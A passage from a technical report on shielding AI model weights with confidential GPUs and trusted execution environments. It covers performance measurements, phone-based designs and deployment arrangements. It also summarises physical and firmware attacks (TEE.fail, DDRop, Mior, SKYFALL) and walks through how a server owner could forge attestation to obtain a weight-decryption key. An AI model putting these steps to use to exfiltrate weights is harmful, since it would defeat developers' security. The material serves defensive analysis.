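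They also wrote a 30-line patch like the one Asad and Grunseid used. With 512 simultaneous requests, it raised throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, against 6,020 without protection. The patch therefore closed about half of the gap and reached 92% of the unprotected speed, although they report that it recovers up to 92% of the gap.

Faster chips lose a larger percentage of their performance to shielding. The same workload lost about 10% on an RTX PRO 6000, a slower server card, and 26% on a B300. The B300 finishes its arithmetic sooner, but its link to the processor is no faster, so transfers take up a larger share of the total time.

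### Large models, training and loading

Shielding slows a model further when it is spread over several GPUs, because Blackwell encrypts the traffic between them. The slowdown depends on how the operator divides the model. Under tensor parallelism, the GPUs share each matrix multiplication and exchange results at every layer. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of about 3% when they split their 229-billion-weight model this way over eight GPUs, and 1.5% over four. Four GPUs still delivered 94% of the throughput of eight, so using more than necessary wasted money and increased the slowdown from shielding.

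Their 1–3% figure also depends on answers being fairly long. Most of the encrypted traffic that slows the model comes from reading the prompt, and a long answer spreads that delay over more tokens. With a 1,024-token prompt, the loss was 14% for 256-token answers and 1% for 2,048-token answers. A service that classifies documents or writes one-line replies would have a loss closer to 14%.

Training exchanges far more data between GPUs. Each step took 11–13% longer on two of the company's own models with about 40 billion weights each. Using an 8-bit number format on one of them raised the slowdown to 24%, because the format sped up the arithmetic but not the encrypted traffic.

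Loading a model is slow because every weight must cross the encrypted link. This explains the 31–41% loss that Martínez Ibarra and colleagues found. Their GPU held one model at a time and kept swapping among three, so it spent much of each 20-minute test loading weights. Half of the requests finished within 40 seconds, compared with 70% without protection. An operator who keeps one model loaded avoids nearly all of this loss.

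Better software can also speed up loading. Yin and Wang reduced the time to load gpt-oss-120b from 287 seconds to 8.4 seconds by sending the weights through several protected channels at once. Both times are for confidential mode, so comparing them doesn't measure how much protection slows loading.

These results all come from single servers. A frontier model that needs several servers would also have to send data between them without the usual direct route from GPU to network card. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB per second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 GB per second between unprotected ones. None of the studies measured how much this slows a model.

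Within one server, speed is no longer a reason to split a model. Saini and colleagues simulated a masked model that ran at less than a tenth of the speed of an unprotected copy. Even a badly configured confidential GPU loses much less speed.

### Shielding a model without a protected GPU

A server's CPU can also run an entire language model inside its TEE. Chrapek and colleagues tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights on recent Intel CPUs, which have built-in circuits for matrix multiplication. On one CPU, throughput was about 5–6% lower in SGX and 6–11% lower in TDX than on the same chip without protection. Isolation therefore causes little slowdown here too, and most of the old 50-fold slowdown must come from using a CPU instead of a GPU and from the tiny enclaves of the time.

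With two processors, the overhead in TDX rose to 12–24%, partly because the link between the chips has to encrypt its traffic. In SGX it reached 230%. The 70-billion-weight model needed both processors and took more than 200 milliseconds per token, the study's limit based on normal reading speed.

For a small model with few users, the main processor can still be cheaper than a GPU. At cloud prices, a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as the main processor for the 7-billion-weight model. The two cost about the same once the server handled 128 short requests at a time. With longer prompts, the GPU became cheaper at far fewer simultaneous requests.

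### TZ-LLM on phone hardware

A phone's TEE normally lacks the memory and the accelerator that a language model needs. Manufacturers reserve only a small amount of protected memory when the phone starts, and they leave the neural processing unit (NPU), the phone's AI accelerator, to the ordinary operating system. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) changed both arrangements.

Enlarging the protected memory is difficult because TrustZone can protect only eight regions, each an unbroken stretch of memory. An 8-billion-weight Llama needs about 8 GB at 8 bits per weight, and other apps usually occupy some of that space, so the phone has to move their data first. Moving the data, starting the software, and reading and decrypting the weights could add 11.6 seconds before the first token.

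TZ-LLM hides much of this delay by loading the model in pieces while it is already working:

1. The TEE asks the ordinary system for a block of memory next to the region it already protects.
2. The ordinary system copies encrypted weights from storage into that block.
3. The TEE extends its protection over the block and only then decrypts the weights.
4. Meanwhile, the processor and NPU compute the layers that have already arrived.
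5. After the answer, the TEE wipes blocks and returns them to the ordinary system, starting with the last one, so the protected region stays unbroken. It can keep the first layers for a faster start next time.

The NPU's full driver has about 60,000 lines of code, any of which could contain a flaw. TZ-LLM leaves that driver in the ordinary system, where it schedules jobs, and adds a driver of about 1,000 lines inside the TEE. Before a protected job, the small driver blocks the ordinary system from the NPU's controls and waits for any running job to finish. It lets the NPU read protected memory only after that, because a job the ordinary system had already started could otherwise copy the weights out.

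Wang and colleagues used TZ-LLM to run four models with 1.1 to 8 billion weights on an Orange Pi board, which has 16 GB of memory and an NPU. The first token took 5–28% longer on average than in an unprotected system that also loaded the weights from storage. After that, the models generated text 1.3–4.9% more slowly. Compared with an unprotected system that already had the weights in memory, TZ-LLM took up to 8.5 times as long to produce the first token, although it took only 13–19% longer for 512-token prompts.

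The NPU made the 8-billion-weight model 12.5 times faster at reading a prompt but only 1.3 times faster at writing its response. Without it, reading a 512-token prompt took 164 seconds. An ordinary phone TEE would therefore be far too slow for long prompts even if it had enough memory, but its writing speed would be tolerable.

*FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from the same institute, avoids the need for one unbroken block of memory by adding a small trusted program that hides individual pages of memory from the ordinary system. The test board could then set aside 8 GB in 0.57 seconds instead of 6.44. Models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights generated text 0.6–6.3% more slowly than without protection.

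A model developer can't install either system on customers' phones alone, because both need changes to the phone's most privileged software, which normally only the manufacturer can make. Memory is also limited. Wu and colleagues found that a OnePlus 12 with 16 GB of memory was using 8.83 GB just after starting, so loading an 8 GB model would force other data out of memory. Both systems are designed to protect against a compromised operating system but don't address physical attacks.

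Virtual machines protected by Arm CCA could eventually offer another way to shield a whole model, but *TZ-LLM* reports that phones don't yet have the hardware for them. In *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025), running a model inside such a machine took 17–22% more instructions. This figure doesn't measure running time or show how fast a protected accelerator would be.

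### Which devices have a protected accelerator

Protected GPUs are still server products. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, a list of hardware that can run confidential software containers, includes the H100, H200, B200 and the server edition of the RTX PRO 6000. NVIDIA separately says the B300 supports confidential computing. The RTX PRO 6000 has 96 GB of memory and doesn't need the special connections of an eight-GPU server, so it is the most practical option for a company that wants one protected GPU on its own premises.

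A desktop owner can run a useful model quickly on a consumer GPU but can't shield it there, because NVIDIA's GeForce line isn't on the list of supported GPUs. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* page lists 32 GB of memory for that card, which is enough for a model with about 14 billion weights at 16 bits.

Small AI computers don't offer a confirmed way to shield a whole model. According to a forum reply, the DGX Spark lacks confidential computing because of its GB10 chip, and the limitation doesn't apply to every product that combines an Arm processor with a Blackwell GPU. In *Enabling NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) and TDISP on Jetson AGX Thor*, a developer asked how to turn the feature on for that robotics computer. The list of supported hardware includes no Jetson module, but it covers only one software system, so it doesn't rule out Jetson support.

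Splitting can still be faster when a machine has an accelerator that its secure hardware can't use. The table lists the largest models in the tests above, although some of the machines could hold more. For example, eight B200s can hold well over 397 billion weights.

| Device class | Largest model shielded whole | Measured cost of protection | Is there still a speed argument for splitting? |
|---|---|---|---|
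| Server with eight B200s | 397 billion weights | 2–11% less throughput | No |
| Server with one H100 | 30 billion | 4–17% less throughput with one model loaded | No |
| Server with one RTX PRO 6000 | 120 billion, at about 4 bits each | About 10% less throughput, measured on a smaller model | No |
| Server with a TEE only on its main processors | 70 billion | 5–11% less throughput on one processor; 12–24% on two with TDX | Only if it also has an ordinary GPU |
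| Phone-class board with modified system software | 8 billion, at 8 bits each | Writing 1–6% slower; first token 5–28% later with TZ-LLM | Very little |
| Ordinary phone | No language model of useful size | No measurement | Yes |
| Consumer PC with a GeForce card | No language model of useful size | No measurement | Yes |
| DGX Spark | None on the GPU | No measurement | Yes |
| Jetson module | Support unconfirmed | No measurement | Yes, unless NVIDIA supports protection there |

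## Does secure hardware hold against the party that owns the machine?

Server hardware on sale today doesn't keep out an owner who is willing to open the case, contrary to the assumption behind the speed measurements above. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers forged attestation reports on Intel and AMD servers, read the memory of protected virtual machines, and ran unprotected workloads that passed NVIDIA's checks. None of them stole a large model's weights, so the consequences for weights described here are inferences from how developers release keys.

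### TEE.fail: stolen attestation keys

Current Intel and AMD servers encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same ciphertext until the encryption key changes. Someone who records the memory traffic can therefore recognise a repeated value without decrypting it. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, calls this repetition in the ciphertext a major root cause of the recent physical attacks.

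In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues did this in *TEE.fail* on servers with DDR5, the current type of server memory. Their interposer cost less than $1,000 in second-hand parts, while earlier work had put such equipment at about $170,000. They also needed control of the operating system, which a device owner already has. They recovered the key used to authenticate the machine's attestation reports from a fully updated Intel server.

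With that key, they could sign an SGX or TDX report for any software on any computer. For the GPU, they presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran the front end of a language model without a TEE, and it passed attestation. The front end relied on dstack, a software kit from Phala Network, the vendor behind one of the speed studies above.

The GPU itself was sound. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as calling the protected virtual machine the "trust anchor" for NVIDIA's scheme. If the processor's report on that machine is false, nothing proves that the GPU's report comes from the same computer.

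Suppose the hospital from the earlier example extracts this key from one of its own Intel servers. It signs a report that describes the developer's virtual machine, adds a valid report from a confidential GPU, and sends both to the key server. Both reports pass the key server's checks, so it sends the weight key to a program the hospital wrote. The hospital then decrypts the weights in ordinary memory, without loading them onto the confidential GPU.

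The closest demonstration is WireTap, an attack on older servers that researchers published a month before TEE.fail. According to the forum review *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the WireTap team needed less than 45 minutes to get a signing key. They used a forged report to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain, and received its secret seed. A key server would release a weight key on the same kind of evidence.

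### DDRop: old data that passes as new

Encryption keeps memory unreadable but doesn't prove that its contents are up to date. If an old encrypted value is still at an address, it decrypts without error. Current server TEEs omit this guarantee, called freshness, so that they can protect large amounts of memory.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer that drops chosen writes on their way to memory, so the processor reads the old contents as if they were new. The parts cost $159, not counting development and assembly. Installing it takes minutes and requires one visit to the machine, after which an attacker who controls the host can run the rest of the attack in software. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that this was the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system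 as well as read its data.

On TDX, the team launched their own virtual machine and replaced its recorded fingerprint with that of a trusted workload. The processor then signed a valid report containing the false fingerprint. This worked in both of TDX's memory-integrity modes. In the default mode, the team could also switch another customer's protected virtual machine into debug mode, and each attempt had a 50% chance of succeeding. They copied its memory in readable form and put the original data back, and the machine kept running with its attestation status unchanged. DDRop also interferes with protected machines on AMD servers, but the team forged reports only on Intel servers.

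For a developer, this is worse in one respect than a stolen signing key. The hospital could start its own virtual machine under the developer's fingerprint and ask for the weight key. The report would come from a genuine, updated processor at the expected site, and there would be no leaked key to revoke. In the default mode, the hospital could instead let the developer's real virtual machine load the model and then copy that machine's memory, including the GPU session keys and, unless the software had erased it, the weight key.

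### Mior and SKYFALL: attacks through software

Two attacks on AMD SEV-SNP that became public in November 2026 don't need an interposer. *Mior* (2026), from ETH Zurich, requires control of the hypervisor (the program that runs the virtual machines), the BIOS (the firmware that starts the computer) and an add-in device such as a graphics card. The machine's owner controls all three.

When an AMD server starts, a security processor on the chip fills in a table of who may use each page of memory. The Mior team diverted some of those entries to a graphics card. Start-up finished without errors, but part of the real table had never been set up. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team could read and change a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. They also copied the fingerprint of a harmless virtual machine into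 a malicious one, so the malicious machine's signed reports described the harmless software. They tested one chip, from AMD's Zen 5 generation, and think Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips may be vulnerable too.

*SKYFALL*, from a team at ETH Zurich and Google, uses data left in the processor's cache after a protected virtual machine fails to start to recover the contents of that machine's registers, the small stores that hold the numbers a processor is working on. The team also recovered a disk-encryption key, but for that test they had changed the virtual machine's software to pause while the key was in the registers. They expect a real attacker could instead step through the virtual machine's execution until the key appeared. A key that decrypts model weights could leak the same way while the virtual machine is using it, although the team didn't test that.

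Mior is the latest of several attacks on how AMD sets up this protection. *RMPocalypse* corrupted the same table in October 2025. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) misled the security processor by rerouting traffic inside the chip, and *Staleus* (2026) gave the security processor and the main cores different views of memory. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues) attacked SEV-SNP through another part of the processor. AMD can patch flaws like these, and a key server can withhold keys from machines without the patch. A developer who ships weights to AMD servers still depends on AMD learning of the next flaw before the machine's owner does.

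Switching to Intel doesn't avoid the problem. Intel's attestation keys pass through main memory, where an interposer can reach them, and Intel can't patch the memory encryption on existing chips. TEE.fail also works on AMD servers. Chuang and colleagues used it to extract signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine on Zen 5, even with a newer AMD feature that stops the host's software from reading encrypted memory.

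Some software attacks only observe the protected machine. AMD's *TDXRay* describes a tool that lets the host trace which parts of memory an Intel TDX machine uses. This probably reveals little about ordinary weights, because a model reads its matrices in the same order whatever numbers they contain. It could reveal more about a user's text, because each token determines which row the model looks up. Another such attack, HyperTheft (2024), extracted model weights from changes in the ciphertexts of encrypted memory.

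### Reports from one machine, connections to another

TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, normally uses a certificate to identify the server. Some confidential-computing systems replace the certificate with attestation evidence, which identifies the software and the type of hardware but not the particular server. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) found in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that an attacker could divert such a connection to a different server. The evidence doesn't cover the server's name, so the connection could end in another data centre, as Sardar and a co-presenter explained at the open-source conference FOSDEM (2026).

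SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported in July that Sardar's team had tested seven ways of tying attestation evidence to the connection. None prevented a relay attack, in which the client checks a genuine machine but encrypts its data to a malicious one. The flaw affected Edgeless Systems' product Contrast and Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp.

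A key server that used such a connection might send the weight key to the wrong machine. To prevent this, the server can have the virtual machine create a pair of encryption keys and include the public key in its signed report. The server then encrypts the weight key with that public key. An attacker who relays the messages can't decrypt the weight key as long as the private key stays inside the TEE.

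Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the researchers broke one way of combining attestation with a connection, not confidential computing as a whole. It recommends completing attestation before supplying any secrets. Anjuna sells a product that works this way, but the argument is sound for a simple relay attack. The recommendation doesn't help against TEE.fail or DDRop, because an attacker who can forge an attestation report can put their own public key in it.

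### What the chipmakers promise

In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirmed that the work extended to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6, and repeated that such physical attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations for the same reason. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD had responded the same way to an earlier physical attack.

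AMD has fixed at least one flaw that it considers outside its threat model. In December 2025, it released fixes for an attack that could run unauthorised code on its security processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* excludes the attack from the threat model because it needs physical access. AMD could fix this flaw in firmware, but deterministic encryption is built into the chip.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Position | Remedy for existing chips |
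|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Access to the memory slots and control of the operating system | Out of scope for Intel and AMD | None for the memory encryption |
| DDRop | One brief visit and control of the host | Physical, so the same exclusions apply | None that adds freshness |
| Mior | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, and an add-in device | Within AMD's threat model, according to the researchers | Security firmware from August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |
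| SKYFALL | Control of the hypervisor | AMD issued a vulnerability number and fixes | Microcode from August 2026; platform firmware planned for November |

The makers' exclusions make sense for a cloud company that guards its own buildings, but they remove much of the protection when the device owner is the suspected thief. De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect customers even from the cloud provider, and that a provider's own staff could install an interposer. Someone who handles the server during shipping or a government that compels access could also install one.

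NVIDIA doesn't appear to have published a reply to TEE.fail. It says its design is meant to withstand interposers on the main processor's memory, but Intel or AMD provides the protection for that memory, and neither promises to stop such attacks. A developer therefore can't rely on NVIDIA's statement as assurance against them.

The unencrypted traffic between H100s is also open to physical attack. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* points out that NVLink is proprietary, so attackers may struggle to get equipment that can decode it. That gives some protection, but people also thought memory interposers were too expensive to build until Chuang and colleagues made one from second-hand parts.

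The older version of SGX for consumer PCs resisted these attacks because the ciphertext changed with every write, but Intel discontinued it. Sakurai says this was partly for performance reasons and doesn't think waiting for robust hardware fixes is realistic as of 2026. TDX's stronger integrity mode prevents DDRop from tampering with another customer's virtual machine but not from forging reports. Amir (2026) reports in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that AMD is building physical protection into its silicon, but this appears to concern its Versal line of programmable chips rather than its server processors.

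### Checking who holds the machine

Some developers now ask for proof of who manages a server. In Sakurai's scheme, an organisation signs a certificate for the unique number of each processor it runs. The key server compares that number with the one in the attestation evidence, which adds about five milliseconds. Intel offers a similar scheme for its processors, and AMD lets registered cloud companies use signing keys that identify the company.

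This check would stop a thief who attacks a server at home and pretends to be a large cloud company. Even a stolen Intel attestation key stays tied to the number of the chip it came from, which wouldn't be on the company's list. The same check would catch a diverted connection.

Proof of location wouldn't stop the hospital, because a developer who supplies it with a model has to approve its processors, and the hospital can install an interposer in any of them. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who have physical access to the approved organisation's machines. Proof of location therefore helps protect weights in a guarded data centre, but adds almost nothing against a customer who owns the server.

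### What a split model inherits

The studies of split models assume a TEE that never leaks. If it does leak, the device owner gets the missing part and can combine it with everything already exposed. The owner can also leave the TEE alone and try to rebuild the secret from the exposed part. Let *t* be the chance that the TEE fails and *s* the chance that the rebuilding works, and suppose the two are independent. The chance of losing the model is then

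1 − (1 − *t*)(1 − *s*).

If *t* is 10% and *s* is 50%, this comes to 55%, compared with 10% for shielding the whole model on equally secure hardware. These inputs are made up, but a split is never more secure than the TEE it depends on. TEESlice comes closest to matching the TEE's security because it exposes only public weights, which keeps *s* small.

The hardware in the two designs may not be equally secure, though. Gu and colleagues point out that data travels between the processor and a confidential GPU along several paths with different formats, which makes the whole system harder to check. A split design doesn't have to trust the GPU, so its protection could in principle fail less often. But both designs would have the same weakness if they used TDX or SEV-SNP on the main processor.

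### Whether a smaller secret is harder to steal

Many of these attacks are suited to stealing small secrets. Intel describes TEE.fail as building a dictionary that links ciphertexts to "low entropy" data, meaning data with few possible values. This would work poorly for reading weights directly, because the processor encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, and the eight 16-bit weights in each block have far too many possible combinations for a dictionary. Encryption keys are easier to steal because a program that uses one can leave a recognisable pattern in memory.

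Chuang and colleagues stole a small secret directly from a Secret Network SGX enclave, which gave them the network's master key without a forged report. Keeping a secret in the processor's cache wouldn't reliably protect it, since they used their control of the host to push the data out into memory.

Secret shuffles may be especially exposed. A program that puts 4,096 numbers into a secret order normally reads or writes memory in that order, so someone who traces its memory use could learn the shuffle. TDXRay can trace memory in units of 64 bytes, which would narrow each position down to 16 possibilities if the numbers are four bytes each. A public model could help identify the right one. Nobody appears to have tried this attack on a split language model, and careful programming could hide the pattern. Designers would have to do this themselves, because AMD considers such side channels out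 of scope.

The amount of protected data matters when a leak is slow. At one kilobyte per second, an attacker would need about eight seconds to take CoreGuard's single 8 KB shuffle, about an hour for the 3.4 MB of adapters calculated earlier, and six months for all 16 GB of an 8-billion-weight model. Whole-model shielding loses the advantage of size if its 32-byte weight key stays in memory. The software can erase the key after loading the model, but an attacker with a forged report could still request another copy.

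The best argument for keeping the secret small is that a small memory is easier to protect well. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel moved to deterministic encryption to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. An adapter or a set of shuffles would fit easily within the old limit, and a future chip could include a small region of fresh, integrity-checked memory. The consumer version of SGX offered something like this, but Intel has discontinued it, and it was also vulnerable to software attacks that leaked data, including Downfall in 2023.

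### Phones

De Meulemeester and colleagues tell owners of phones and ordinary laptops not to worry about DDRop, because the attack targets confidential-computing servers, not because phone TEEs are stronger. TEE.fail, Mior and SKYFALL don't test phones either, so none of these results is evidence that phones have a better record.

Many phones are harder to tap physically because their memory is stacked directly on top of the processor, which leaves no slot for an interposer. But TrustZone mainly controls which software can access protected memory and doesn't itself encrypt it, so an attacker who reached the connection between the memory and the processor might find readable data. Researchers have also repeatedly found flaws in the privileged software of TrustZone systems. A developer who keeps part of a model in a phone's TEE depends on the manufacturer to fix those flaws and on the phone's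 owner to install the updates.

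## Weights with partners and on edge devices

Despite the attacks described above, several developers have agreed to put proprietary models on hardware that other companies own. They mostly rely on confidential GPUs, but it is unclear from their announcements how much they would trust those GPUs with their best weights.

### NVIDIA's design for customer sites

NVIDIA made the first general release of its open-source software design for this purpose in May 2026, according to its *Reference Implementations*. Besides privacy, NVIDIA promises customers less dependence on metered access and more predictable costs.

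In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the AI model's developer builds the virtual machine and sets the conditions for releasing the key, while a separate key-release authority runs the key server. The customer decides what data goes in, where the answers go and what the system logs. The developer never gets access to the customer's systems or logs.

The developer therefore can't see what people ask the model to do. It could build a filter for harmful requests into the virtual machine, but its staff wouldn't notice someone trying hundreds of ways around that filter. A customer could misuse a dangerous model this way without stealing it.

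Security also depends on where the key is kept. In the earlier hospital example, the key server was outside the hospital's control. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the developer loads the key and the release policy into a key-management system on the customer's premises. This suits customers who keep their servers off the internet, but it puts the encrypted weights and their key in the same building. The design calls for hardware-backed key storage, which should be harder to open than a server, but it doesn't protect against a dishonest key-release administrator. The developer therefore needs to make sure the customer doesn't fill that role.

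NVIDIA considers most physical attacks out of scope and says the servers should be in physically secure data centres. At a customer's site, the customer employs the guards. The design can stop an administrator who tries to get the weights without physically attacking the servers, but it doesn't cover a customer who approves the theft.

### Which developers have agreed

The server maker Dell announced most of the known arrangements in May 2026. NVIDIA reported that Google's Gemini 3.0 was available in preview on Dell servers with Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode. DataCentreNews UK and an apparent copy of Dell's press release, Barchart's *Dell Technologies Closes the Gap Between AI Ambition and AI Outcomes*, call the model Gemini 3 Flash. Flash is Google's name for its faster, cheaper models. If they are right, Google was offering customers a local copy of a good model but not its most valuable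 one.

SpaceXAI said it would offer its Grok models on customers' premises or in a hybrid arrangement. In its May announcement, NVIDIA said SpaceXAI's "latest" models would be available this way, with confidential computing to protect the weights. NVIDIA now lists this among its customer success stories, but doesn't name a site where Grok is running.

The evidence for OpenAI is weaker. ServeTheHome listed OpenAI among developers that would offer frontier models on customers' premises. NVIDIA says only that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, will connect to Dell's data platform, and that the two companies will explore further connections. Neither step requires OpenAI to hand over any weights.

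ServeTheHome also noticed that Anthropic was missing from Dell's list. Anthropic has considered the idea. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, lists customers' premises and edge providers among the places where a developer might deploy a hidden model, but it describes design principles rather than a product. Mistral's platform runs on Dell racks, according to Fierce Network's *Dell builds a sovereign AI stack for the on-prem era*, but this doesn't establish that Mistral shields its weights there.

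NVIDIA's Confidential Bare Metal lets a developer run and check the entire software stack on whole servers in someone else's building. With a confidential virtual machine, the building's operator still runs the hypervisor underneath. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, dates the launch to 21 October 2026 and says Google Cloud will support it on some of its largest GPU systems. NVIDIA also extended confidential computing to Grace Blackwell NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs that could hold a model of several terabytes.

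### Hiding weights or hiding data

Other companies use the same chips with a different aim, to keep customers' data private. Cohere's Model Vault, for example, runs Cohere's models on servers reserved for one customer. In September 2026, Cohere added a version that combines confidential GPUs with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that this version is meant to stop both Cohere and the cloud provider from reading the customer's data.

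| Arrangement | What the companies promise to hide | From whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini on Dell servers | Weights and customers' data | The customer can't read the weights; Google can't read the data | Preview in May 2026 |
| Grok on Dell servers | Weights and customers' data | The customer can't read the weights; SpaceXAI can't read the data | Announced in May 2026 |
| Deepgram's speech models, with the security company Fortanix | Weights and audio | Whoever runs the customer's servers | Listed by NVIDIA as a current use |
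| Cohere's Model Vault | Customers' data | Cohere and the cloud provider | On sale since September 2026 |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | Users' data | Everyone who builds or runs the system | In development with Google and NVIDIA |

A customer who wants to hide data needs to know that the developer's software won't keep a copy. Cohere plans to publish the code that serves the model so outsiders can check it for logging or leaks. Publishing that code wouldn't help Cohere protect its weights from a customer who owned the server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting data and protecting weights as independent goals and recommend a separate design for each.

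Apple's arrangement is also meant to protect data. Google Cloud says it combines Intel TDX with confidential Blackwell GPUs to meet Apple's privacy commitments. The choice is evidence that Apple trusts this hardware inside Google's guarded buildings, but not that Apple would trust it in the hands of a customer who wanted to steal a model.

None of the shielded deployments in the table splits a language model between secure and ordinary hardware. But they all run on servers, where splitting has little benefit, so a phone maker or app developer may still have shipped a split model without announcing it. This report has no confirmed commercial example.

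### The Weight Custody Manifest

Each of these arrangements needs rules for when a machine may have the key. In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for writing and enforcing such rules. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique described its aim as protecting the model from the customer.

Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes an exchange much like the key release explained earlier. A key broker issues a single-use challenge, and the signed evidence must cover that challenge, a transport key and the program's fingerprint. Covering the transport key defends against simple relay attacks. The developer can later withdraw access by refusing to issue the next key, provided the program erases the old one.

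OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two public clouds. But its public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program together in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests check the protocol's logic but skip the cryptographic check of the GPU, so a developer whose code passes them all still has to test the actual servers.

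The standard can't detect a forged report signed with a stolen hardware key, because the signature is valid. OPAQUE acknowledges this and refers users to the research on physical attacks. The manifest is therefore most useful against honest customers' mistakes, such as moving a model to an unapproved server or leaving old firmware in place.

### Four places to put a model

The right combination of hardware and other safeguards depends on who is likely to attack.

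| Case | Likely attacker | Options | What remains exposed | Most useful extra measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model in a partner's data centre | An employee, an intruder or a state that pressures the partner | Whole-model shielding on servers the developer runs | Memory slots and GPU packages | Guards, approved processors, limits on outgoing data |
| The same model on a customer's premises | The customer, or staff acting with its approval | Whole-model shielding, a weaker local model or remote access | All the weights if a physical attack works | Sealed hardware and an outside key server |
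| Private fine-tune on a phone | A rival who buys the phone | Secret adapters in the TEE, whole-model shielding by the manufacturer or remote access | The public part and the model's answers | Answer limits, short-lived keys and updates |
| Model in a vehicle or robot | The owner, a rival who buys one or an enemy who captures one | A less valuable model, secret adapters or a sealed module | The same weights in every unit | Tamper sensors and a simpler backup model |

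### A partner's data centre

A dishonest employee is more likely to steal the weights here than the cloud company itself is. Confidential Bare Metal fits this case well because it should remove the hypervisor control that Mior and SKYFALL needed, although the partner's staff can still reach the memory slots.

Guards, locked cages and cameras can address that if the developer can inspect them. Two people should have to be present whenever someone opens a server, because DDRop's hardware takes only minutes to install. The developer can also refuse keys to any processor that isn't on its list for that building.

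Jain and colleagues add a software measure called CloakLM. Serving programs normally put weights in large, unbroken blocks of GPU memory, so someone who copies the raw memory can work out where each layer begins. CloakLM shuffles the layers, scatters the blocks across physical memory and slows copying over the link to the main processor. It runs at close to normal speed and doesn't need secure hardware. It aims to make theft harder, but it fails against anyone who can read the map of where the pieces went. The scattered weights are still readable, so a patient thief might reassemble them.

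A limit on outgoing data helps against an intruder who breaks into the serving software. Suppose a site serves 500 people at a time at 20 tokens a second each. At four bytes per token, it needs to send only 40 KB a second. A thief who used that whole allowance would need 234 days to copy the 810 GB model from earlier, which is longer than the average lag between closed and open models. Compressing the weights to four bits each first would cut that to 59 days. The developer has to control the device that enforces the limit. The limit also does nothing against someone who copies the memory with a probe and carries the data out by hand.

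A developer worried about attacks by a state would still choose its own isolated building, as the SL5 draft recommends. Another might think that its own staff are as easy for a state to infiltrate as a cloud company's, and that it would lose the market if it waited years for a building. The two disagree about how likely the partner is to be the weakest point, and there is little public evidence on that.

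### A customer's premises

On a customer's premises, the developer can't rely on guards or cameras. The limit on outgoing data also loses most of its value, since a customer who reads the weights from memory doesn't have to send them over the limited connection.

Short-lived keys have a similar weakness. A key that expires every day limits how long a customer can keep using the model after a contract ends. But WireTap extracted a signing key in under an hour, so a prepared thief would still have plenty of time to steal the weights before a daily key expired, and could keep using them afterward.

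Keeping the key server with the developer is still worthwhile because the developer sees every key request, can require patches and can stop a suspicious machine from restarting. The developer wouldn't detect a good forgery, but would require an explanation from a customer who asked for five keys in a week.

Tamper detection has to work without the customer's help. A sticker that shows someone has opened the case is useful only if the developer inspects it before the thief has finished. A sealed server that erases its keys when opened would be better, but the customer could practise on another unit and then try to defeat the sensors. RAND's proposed module for holding weights is meant to solve this problem, but it isn't on sale yet.

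People disagree about whether to ship a frontier model partly because they disagree about whose losses count. As a made-up example, suppose a customer would pay $20 million a year for a local copy, and the site has a 1% chance a year of leaking the weights. If a leak would cost the developer $1 billion, its expected loss is $10 million and the deal looks profitable. But if the leak would also do $5 billion of harm to other people, the total expected loss is $60 million, which makes the deal look reckless. Two companies could agree on all these numbers and still choose differently, depending on whether they count the harm to others.

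If a developer refuses to place its strongest model on a customer's hardware, a customer that can't send its records away, such as a hospital, must go without any abilities it needs that only that model has.

### A private fine-tune on a phone

A rival can buy the phone, install the app and spend months attacking it at home. The developer can't keep physical custody of the phone or expect its owner to report tampering. But the secret is also less valuable, because the rival can already download the public model.

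TEESlice is the most suitable of the split designs because its small private adapters could fit in an ordinary phone's protected memory. The developer would normally need the manufacturer's permission to run code there. A manufacturer could instead protect the whole model with software like TZ-LLM, which uses much more memory but doesn't rely on TEESlice's design, which researchers have barely tested on text.

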